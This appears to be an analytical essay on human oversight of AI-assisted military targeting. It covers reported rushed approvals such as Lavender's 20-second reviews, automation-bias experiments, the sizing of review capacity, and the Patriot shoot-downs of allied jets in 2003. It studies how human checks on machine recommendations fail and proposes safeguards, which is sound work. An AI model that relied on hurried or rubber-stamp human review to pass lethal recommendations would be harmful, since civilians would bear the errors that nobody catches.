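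In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Lt. Col. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer writing in a personal capacity, says it is a misunderstanding to think that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. Analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders decide. He warns that reviewers may confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it.

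These accounts show that people had roles in the process, but not how long anyone spent on a target, how many people shared the work or how often a reviewer said no. Tollast and colleagues note that there is little detailed public data on whether recent campaigns included sufficient checks. The Pentagon could disclose much of this without revealing secrets about any particular target. The distribution of review times, given separately for prepared and new targets, would be enough to start with. An average would hide the hurried cases.

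Cooper also said that AI cuts processes that took hours or days to seconds, but he didn't mean that approval takes seconds. Some of the time saved is unrelated to approval. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites an Air Force general who credits AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

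The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, describes a system that marked people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its six main sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Dawn reports that they had served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

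The officers told +972 Magazine that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war. At one stage the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. According to the investigation, the army gave sweeping approval for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, and didn't require them to examine the intelligence behind a name or check thoroughly why the machine had chosen it. One source told Abraham that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

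Sources also said about 10% of the people marked were marked in error, according to Global Player, which carries an interview with Abraham. If that rate held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Being on the list did not necessarily mean being bombed, and the article's sources describe only the early weeks of the war.

The 20 reviewers in the earlier example could check 37,000 names in about one ten-hour day at 20 seconds per name, or in 37 days at 12 minutes per name. The shorter check was also almost useless for catching the most likely mistake. Confirming that the target is a man would catch a woman the system had marked by accident, but not a male civil defence worker or a man with a militant's old phone. Twenty seconds might be enough to identify a tank, but membership of an armed group usually doesn't show in a picture, so a reviewer would have to read the evidence.

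The Israeli military disputes the account. According to The Cove, it acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, designed "to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It described the investigation's figures as "baseless in fact". In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, it said that under its rules analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

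Part of this disagreement may be between rules and practice, since an army can require an independent examination while a tired officer spends 20 seconds on it. But the two sides also contradict each other on the figures. Six insiders' accounts are better evidence than one, but the insiders are anonymous. The 20-second figure comes from a single source describing one person's habit, so it should not be treated as the average for the whole army. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file could settle the question if the army kept them, but no outsider has been able to examine them.

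In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an international relations scholar classes Lavender, like Maven, as decision support because humans ultimately make the decisions. That is right, and nobody claims that Lavender launched strikes by itself. But the classification applies equally whether an officer takes 20 seconds or an hour to approve a strike.

### Sorting cases by the harm they could do

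Because not every target deserves the same attention, one widely used approach is to tier authority by expected harm. A junior officer can approve a strike on an isolated radar, while a senior officer decides whether to hit a relay tower beside a hospital. The United States already does this for its most sensitive targets. Hart proposes a "command rheostat", which would tighten control over strikes on strategic targets that might bring a war closer to nuclear use and loosen it for strikes on enemy artillery. At the loosest setting, he would accept strikes that no person has decided on.

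Tollast and colleagues argue that some loosening is unavoidable. British ministers and senior officers grew used to following sensitive operations closely when planned strikes might come once every few weeks. If there were hundreds a day, mid-level and even junior commanders would have to approve most of them. A Ministry of Defence official told the researchers that the results of a strike now appear on social media at once and ministers face immediate demands to account for them. Ministers may therefore dislike delegating approval, and could allow less risk when commanders need more freedom.

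Tiering makes good use of scarce time, as the example with 900 prepared targets shows. Its weakness is that the harm estimate determines who reviews the case. Suppose the database lists the fish-packing shed as an industrial building that is empty at night. The estimate is then zero, so the case goes to the most junior officer for the shortest review. If families moved into the shed yesterday, the case should have gone to the top tier. The admiral can reduce this risk by sending cases upwards when the estimate is uncertain as well as when it is high. A strike in a town with no clear view of who is inside would then go to a senior officer even if the expected number of deaths was zero.

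Another common proposal is to require a second reviewer. The Cove suggests this for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected harm, or when an ally's system made the recommendation, with a maximum delay fixed beforehand. If two reviewers each catch 80% of wrong identifications and their mistakes are independent, together they would miss only 4%. Their mistakes won't be independent if both read the same summary, or if the second knows that the first has approved the strike, since people tend to go along with a judgement someone else has already made. The second reviewer should therefore start with the images and decide before learning the first reviewer's decision.

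Having two people review every target would halve the time available for each review unless the headquarters hired more reviewers. Adding a second review only for the riskiest tenth would take much less time. At 1,000 targets a day, 100 extra reviews of 12 minutes each would take 1,200 minutes, a tenth of the time the 20 reviewers have.

### Minimum times and limits on volume

The admiral could also set a minimum review time, for example by locking the approval button for ten minutes for any strike on a town. The lock is easy to enforce and audit, but an officer can easily defeat it by spending the ten minutes on something else. The officer also has to be able to override the lock when ten minutes is too long, such as when a launcher is raising its missile. Someone outside the targeting cell should then examine every override within a day, or a hurried cell will soon override the lock routinely.

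Officers also need to know how to use the time they have. The Cove proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the team can verify the target independently of the AI. The legal officer in its account had 30 seconds, which would allow six seconds a question. The most interesting question is the last: what would the commander want to know with ten more seconds? If officers keep giving the same answer, staff should start gathering that information in advance.

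A minimum time also limits how many strikes a headquarters can approve. Three approving officers who each work 600 minutes and must spend ten on every case can handle 180 cases a day. It would be more honest to set that limit openly, by turning the formula round:

maximum targets = reviewers × working minutes ÷ required review time

Twenty reviewers with a combined 12,000 minutes a day can review 400 nominations if they must spend 30 minutes on each. The software may find thousands more, but those have to wait. If the admiral wants 800 reviewed each day, she can find another 20 reviewers or tell her staff in writing to spend 15 minutes on each. Either way, someone with authority has chosen the review time, whereas without a requirement it shrinks whenever the software speeds up.

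The limit should apply to nominations entering the queue, because reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If it applied only to approved strikes, a cell could receive 5,000 nominations and still have only 2.4 minutes for each. The admiral would also have to exempt defence against an attack in progress. A program would usually decide which 400 come first, so its ranking would matter even more than before.

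Many officers would object that an enemy won't observe any such limit. Tollast and colleagues often heard practitioners say that Britain's enemies don't feel bound by legal and ethical rules, and that slowing down to follow those rules creates an unacceptable risk. The team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors and weapons across the forces, lists as a principle that assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards take time because they add steps, even when software carries out some of them. The researchers are mostly right, although a legal review finished a month earlier can save time on the day of the strike.

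The objection has some force when the targets are an enemy's missiles, but much less when they are a long list of barracks and warehouses. Striking more targets also does not necessarily bring victory closer. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with winning. The war was still going on in late November, almost nine months after that first day. A slower campaign might have done no better, but a commander considering a limit should ask what the four-hundred-and-first target would contribute, which will often be very little.

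### Approving a whole class in advance

The fastest remedy is to approve a class of targets beforehand, so that officers don't repeat the full review for each one. The admiral might approve any missile launcher on the coast road that is at least 500 metres from a building and that two different kinds of sensor have seen in the last five minutes. An officer then only has to confirm that the vehicle meets those conditions. Doctrine already recommends making decisions in advance for time-sensitive targets, and this extends that practice.

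Approving targets as a class works well when a person can quickly check whether something belongs to the class. An officer can see the shape of a launcher and the location of a road. The vehicle by the shed would get a full review because the buildings around it put it outside the class.

If the former officers' account is accurate, Lavender shows how approving targets by class can go badly wrong. The army had approved suspected militants as a class and let officers adopt the software's lists of who belonged to it. Reviewers didn't have to read the intelligence behind those lists, so confirming that a target fitted the class meant little more than confirming that the target was on the list.

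A commander should approve a class of targets only if reviewers can check whether a target belongs to it without relying on the system that proposed the target. The approval also needs an expiry date. If Tarsk starts moving families along the coast road at night, strikes under a rule that was reasonable two days earlier could kill many of them.

### Is retained authority enough?

Some experienced commanders would reject much of this as the wrong standard. David Deptula told Task & Purpose that "the standard that matters" is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". There is a good argument for requiring only that. Commanders know the situation, and military law already holds them responsible. A fixed number of minutes for review would be too long when a missile is incoming and too short when a strike might hit a hospital. A rule made in Washington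 could also stop an officer from saving a convoy she can see is in danger.

Critics reply that an officer can keep her authority but have no chance to use it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that the speed and scale of attacks planned with AI can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. An officer with 22 seconds for each case can still refuse any strike, but she doesn't have time to find out which ones she should refuse.

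Deptula's wording is compatible with this reply, since he refers to appropriate judgement, not just a signature. An officer who can't examine the evidence isn't exercising much judgement. The disagreement is over whether to trust commanders to allow enough time for this, or to require them to state the time in advance and hold them accountable for it.

The admiral can add reviewers, limit nominations or hold back a convoy, so it makes sense to let her choose the pace and to judge her by that choice. The officer at minute 27 has none of these powers. She can reject the launcher as a target, or ask for another image while the next four cases wait, but if she does that all morning, somebody will ask why her desk is so slow. She is likely to start approving faster unless the admiral has said beforehand that this kind of slowness is acceptable.

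## Why reviewers accept machine recommendations

An officer whose superiors complain about slow reviews has a reason to approve quickly, but people also go along with software when nobody is rushing them. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

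This is an observation of one man, and it doesn't include how often he or the software was wrong. He had little way of knowing whether all the recommendations in a given week were right. If he accepted 300 in a week and they were all right, accepting them did no harm, and checking each one for ten minutes would have taken 50 hours.

### When trust is justified

It is often sensible to follow a system that is usually right. Suppose software suggests refuelling routes and gets 99 in 100 right. A planner who accepts them all unchecked will occasionally lose the use of a tanker for an afternoon, but that is probably a smaller loss than the time needed to check every route. Accepting a wrong recommendation is automation bias when the error matters and the reviewer could reasonably have caught it.

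An officer may approve a strike on a vehicle that software has wrongly identified as a launcher. She has trusted the software too much if she never opened a second image, one click away, that shows a refrigeration unit on the vehicle's roof. But if the vehicle is a Tarsk decoy that no available sensor could expose, more scrutiny would not have prevented her mistake.

Psychologists also distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The analyst who misses the launcher under the fishing net because no yellow box appeared has made an error of omission. Most of the experiments below test only errors of commission.

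### Why it is easier to agree

Reviewers pay less attention when mistakes are rare. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day will see two or three mistakes daily if the software is wrong once in 20 cases, but only one every ten days if it is wrong once in 500. At the lower rate, she will mostly learn that checking finds nothing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

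In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, participants became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired. Automatic cues didn't improve their detection at times of day when they were alert, but their performance with the cues didn't get worse with fatigue.

A heavy workload makes reviewers more likely to accept a machine's recommendation unchecked, because checking is the part of the job they can skip without anyone noticing that day.

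People may also lose the skill they need to disagree with a machine's recommendation. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI will take over technical and tactical detail and leave people more time for larger choices, such as how to comply with the law of war. But analysts who stop doing the detailed work, and planners who stop drafting, may lose what that work taught them. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence on how quickly military analysts lose such skills.

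Blame can push reviewers in either direction. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results were the same. This should make an officer reluctant to approve a strike. In a cell that accepts nearly every recommendation, however, refusal is the decision that needs defending. If she refuses to strike a suspected launcher and it sinks a ship, investigators will see that she overruled a system that was 94% confident. If she approves the strike and the vehicle turns out to be a lorry, she can point out that the software recommended it and that the analyst and the lawyer agreed.

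Reviewers also accept recommendations because rejecting them takes more work. Accepting may take one click, while rejecting may mean choosing a reason from a menu, writing a note, phoning the analyst and finding another target for an aircraft that is already in the air.

### Experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on AI advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

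People least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 29% for people with some familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people with a little knowledge, who think they understand AI but don't yet recognise its limits. Some of the changes were improvements, so these percentages measure how readily people deferred, not how often they were wrong to do so.

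The participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. Those who got all five rounds right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. A trained analyst who stays in practice might therefore resist bad advice better than these civilians did.

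People deferred far more in a harder and more disturbing task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a drone-warfare simulation with 135 people from a university sample and then 423 people online. Each participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as containing enemies and half as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants recalled whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

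The robot randomly disagreed with participants half the time. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. They reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates. They did so even though the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

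These findings don't show that officers reverse two-thirds of their decisions to kill when a machine disagrees. The participants were civilians relying on a fading memory, and they couldn't look at the marked image again. They also got no feedback that could have shown them the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, but an approving officer, like the participants, often doesn't learn whether her earlier decisions were right. Participants who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with (about 49% in the laboratory, against 66% for those who held firm), so uncertainty probably made them easier to sway.

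Professional expertise doesn't necessarily stop reviewers from relying too heavily on machine recommendations. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

### Experiments with cadets and military personnel

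The newer studies with military participants are more reassuring about automation bias. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier civilian survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, and the civilians 18.2%. These estimates adjust for sex, age, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

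Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure seems a poor guide to how people treat good advice that contradicts them. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, or roughly 520 of the easier ones. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Because the researchers define following advice as switching one's answer, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

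The figures for wrong advice have the same problem, because they include rounds in which the AI backed a wrong answer and nobody had a reason to switch. This probably doesn't explain the cadets' advantage. They were right more often in practice, so wrong advice would have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to be misled.

A much larger study went further and found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on the software, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026),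 writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. He says legal scholars often assume automation bias without evidence, but he also notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These results should make critics less certain that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But someone who distrusts software in general and hesitates to approve the strikes it recommends can still fail to spot a bad one. People may also judge a few scenarios in an experiment differently from the four-hundredth case of a long shift. The source who reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets was describing wartime practice in the same country's armed forces.

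Orders could explain part of that difference. If a headquarters tells its staff to adopt a list, reviewers who accept the names on it are obeying orders rather than showing bias. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little to change a threshold their superiors had set.

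In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. No option was objectively correct. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers for other reasons. Nothing in these results suggests that the robot had more influence than the human adviser.

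In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested software that labels objects on a screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 2026). The labels made no significant difference to decisions about whether to shoot in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. An officer working from a summary of an intercepted message and a blurred frame can judge much less for herself.

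### What time limits and high stakes do

The clearest tests of time pressure come from outside the armed forces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first judged whether the faces matched, then saw an automated system's decision. They relied on the system more when they had less time.

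In an experiment on pathology images, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found a modest effect in the same direction. Under time pressure, a measure of how much its 28 participants relied on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55. Relying more on advice isn't always worse, since the advice may be good, but *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure made people worse at judging when to use AI advice and slightly less accurate overall.

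The evidence is mixed on whether people become more careful when lives are at stake. The Israeli personnel were more wary of the software when a strike threatened more civilians. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), by contrast, participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice. That result is only a trend, and the experiment wasn't about targeting. Still, it suggests that a long review isn't necessarily a good one, because a worried reviewer may use the extra time to persuade herself that the machine is right.

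### How many errors get through

A simple formula connects these findings to a headquarters' daily work:

errors that pass = recommendations × machine error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

If software makes 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers miss 70% of the wrong ones, then 35 errors get through. Automation bias raises the share of errors that reviewers miss. The figures in the table are invented because nobody has published real ones for Maven or any similar system.

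| Situation | Recommendations | Machine error rate | Share missed | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5% | 70% | 35 |
| Better software, same review time | 1,000 | 4% | 70% | 28 |
| Better software, shorter reviews | 1,000 | 4% | 90% | 36 |
| Much better software, no useful review | 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 10 |
| Better software, shorter reviews, more targets | 3,000 | 2% | 90% | 54 |

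In the third row, the developers have cut the software's error rate by a fifth, but the commander has used the improvement to justify shorter reviews. Reviewers now miss 90% of the errors, which cancels the whole gain. This could go unnoticed because the software is more accurate and a human still approves every strike.

The fourth row supports the case for improving the software rather than the reviewer. Once the error rate drops below 3.5%, fewer errors pass than at the start, even if the reviewers catch nothing. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should accept that result. But the force could no longer claim that human review makes its strikes safer, and it would have no backup if the error rate jumped when the snow came.

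The last row shows that a force can also lose the benefit of more accurate software by using it to make more recommendations. The software's error rate is less than half what it was at the start, but more errors pass review because the number of recommendations has tripled. Neither the formula nor the DASH error rates account for how serious each error is.

### The danger of refusing good advice

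A commander could reduce the share of errors that reviewers miss by telling them to distrust the software, but they would then reject more of its correct recommendations too. Suppose reviewers initially miss 70% of the 50 errors (35) and reject 10% of the 950 correct recommendations (95). After a warning about automation bias, they miss only 50% of the errors (25) but reject 20% of the correct recommendations (190). They now catch ten more errors and reject 95 more correct recommendations.

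Rejecting some good recommendations in order to avoid errors could be very worthwhile if the errors are strikes on families and the rejected targets are warehouses that will still be there tomorrow. It would be a terrible choice if the recommendations were warnings about incoming missiles. Rejecting a recommendation isn't always cautious either, since a good recommendation might be not to attack.

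In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. The Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made nearly the reverse mistake, accepting their system's wrong identification. Training people against only one of these failures may make the other more likely.

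### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The West Point results are encouraging for training, but they can't prove that training made the difference. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to it, and the civilians answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short course could increase deference if it turns a wary beginner into somebody with a little knowledge. This is only a reason for caution, because their survey compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned.

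A better course would probably spend less time on how neural networks work and more on how this system fails. An analyst on the Tarsk operation could study fifty vehicles the model mislabelled on that coast, mixed with fifty it labelled correctly. A course made up only of failures would teach analysts to reject everything.

Having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, another popular idea, doesn't prevent deference by itself. Participants in the aircraft, drone and face-matching experiments all recorded an answer first, and many still changed it. Because no one skipped this step, those experiments can't show whether it reduced deference. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They note that similar measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task, but planning meals is very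 different from approving a strike.

The strongest argument for recording an analyst's first judgement is that a supervisor can then count how often the software changed his mind and, where the truth later emerges, how often the change was right. In Maven, the yellow box draws the analyst's attention to the vehicle, so his judgement can't be fully independent. The screen could still hide the label and the score until he has typed his own answer. This might add 20 seconds to each case, or about five and a half hours over 1,000 cases, so a busy cell might reserve it for vehicles near homes.

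Planting test errors would measure the number missing from the formula, which is the share of mistakes that reviewers miss. Airport security already does something like this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A headquarters could slip 20 known mistakes into a day's recommendations and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approved 14, the share missed would be about 70%, though with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 85%. Planted errors would also make mistakes less rare, which might help reviewers stay attentive.

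The method hasn't had a comparable test in targeting. The software must make it impossible for a planted target to be sent to a weapon, and a reviewer who suspects a test may treat a real case less seriously. Each test also uses review time. The safest place to begin is an exercise or a copy of yesterday's queue. The planted errors would have to resemble the software's real ones, because a reviewer who catches a bus labelled as a launcher may still miss a refrigerated lorry labelled as one.

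Displaying uncertainty works only if the display is truthful and people respond to it. In the aircraft experiments, a note described some advisers as having undergone "extensive testing and training" and others as "still undergoing" it. The note raised the civilians' rate of switching on AI advice by less than two percentage points on average. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often for the supposedly well-tested advisers, human or AI, which Kahn and colleagues see as a sign of good calibration. But the researchers had randomised which advice was correct, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a note that was no guide to accuracy. A supplier's exaggerated claim, shown on screen, could have the same effect.

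The evidence on explanations is the most contradictory. In the Israeli study they reduced aversion and, according to its abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky says more detailed information removed the gap between human and machine sources. As with the reasons shown to battle managers in DASH 2, this is an improvement only when the recommendation is good. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, accuracy was higher with explanations written by generative AI than with no explanation or with a standard technique that highlights which inputs influenced the result. The title of an earlier paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), is similarly positive. But Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, and say the most effective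 designs get people to verify the output independently.

This suggests judging an explanation by how much easier it makes checking the recommendation. "The vehicle's length, location and recent movements are consistent with a missile launcher" gives the officer nothing to check, however careful it sounds, and would also fit many refrigerated lorries. A better screen would show the sharpest image of the vehicle's roof beside pictures of a launcher and a local lorry, which she could compare in 15 seconds. If the image is too blurred to tell which it is, she will at least know that before she decides.

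## Supervising weapons that act unless stopped

No aircraft attacks the vehicle beside the fish-packing shed unless the officer at minute 27 approves the attack. The frigate escorting the convoy has its missile defences on automatic, so they fire at an incoming missile unless someone in the crew stops them. A tired supervisor on the frigate can therefore do harm just by looking away, without having to click anything as the approving officer does.

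The Joint Chiefs expect this on-the-loop supervision to become more common. Air defence crews have done it for over 40 years, and their record is the best evidence of how well it works.

### Decisions made before switching on

Because the crew will have seconds at best to react, the ship's captain makes most of the decisions before switching the system on. The captain might limit it to a wedge of sea and air facing Tarsk's coast, to the four hours the convoy needs to get through, and to anything flying towards the ship below 50 metres at more than 200 metres a second. Friendly aircraft must keep to an agreed corridor and answer a coded radio query. The captain also decides when the crew must go back to manual control, for instance whenever a rescue helicopter takes off. Once the system is on, the crew watches it and can stop it from firing.

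The names of the modes vary between systems, but the main difference is what happens if nobody acts.

| Mode | What the software does | What the crew does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the radar picture | Picks the target and fires | Nothing fires |
| Semi-automatic | Tracks and classifies objects and prepares the shot | Authorises each launch | Nothing fires |
| Automatic | Does all that and launches | Watches and can stop it | It fires |
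| Automatic, launchers on standby | The same, but can't launch yet | Makes the launchers ready | Nothing fires until the launchers are ready |

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, has semi-automatic and automatic modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off for over 35 years. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which catalogues 28 air defence systems, found that short-range defences for ships and bases usually have a manual and an automatic mode. In automatic mode, many of these defences take only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

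Bode and Watts argue that human control over weapons that act unless stopped has in some situations become meaningless, and that armed forces have quietly come to accept this as normal. They are right that nobody can deliberate about a target in six seconds, but a rule requiring deliberation would leave a frigate undefended. It would be more honest to say that the captain approved the shot in advance than that the sailor at the console supervised it. The captain would then be judged on the weapon's settings.

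### When a veto is real

A person can stop a weapon only if this condition holds:

time before release > time to notice + understand + decide + transmit

Suppose a battery's radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, approaching at 1 kilometre a second. The battery has at most 60 seconds to respond, and its radar and computer use the first ten to track and classify the missile. The interceptor also averages 1 kilometre a second and must meet the missile at least 15 kilometres out. The missile reaches that point after 45 seconds and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, so the battery must launch it by the 30th second. The supervisor therefore has 20 seconds. If she needs five to notice the alert, ten to understand it, five to decide and two to send the order, her order will come two seconds too late.

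She has even those 20 seconds only if the software waits to fire after classifying the target. Designers can build in a delay, but launching an interceptor at the last moment leaves little chance of a second shot if it misses. Patriot crews can also abort an interceptor in flight, which in this example would give her up to 15 more seconds.

It is hard to stay alert enough to notice when a weapon should be stopped. An American general described the Patriot crew's job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

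Operators can take far longer to understand a failure than designers allow for. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The first failures took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open, partly because neither valve's indicator had made the problem clear to them.

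### The Tornado

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, and Hawley says the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous cases badly. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 paper, but he says his warning had no effect.

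Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the second jet had begun its descent when a US Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The battery's crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent a coded query to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the jet.

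The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq, so they were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The jet's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery didn't have the codes loaded for a simpler, unencrypted query. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

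The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have given them better evidence as well as more time to think. Their decision not to wait is understandable, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

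In this first shoot-down, the crew accepted the software's mistake and decided to fire, so it wasn't really a failed veto. CNAS says the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement, and the British account also describes the crew making the decision. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

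### The F/A-18

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries only wanted to prepare when he ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

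A Central Command summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a conflicting account of whether anyone meant to fire. According to the summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed, and the centre ordered two launches.

If Hawley is right, the new safeguard helped cause the accident by turning an order to get ready into an order to shoot. The officer giving the order either didn't know this or forgot under stress. A safer design would require separate actions to prepare a launcher and to release it. If Central Command is right, the operators treated agreement between reports as confirmation, although all the reports were wrong about the same jet.

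### What the Army changed

Hawley reports that the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anybody to ask permission, so this largely removed Patriot from the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

In the longer term the U.S. Army added oversight of launch decisions, included similar incidents in training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Army said in December 2004 that it had also changed hardware, software and tactics. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted all aircrews to test their identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of failure.

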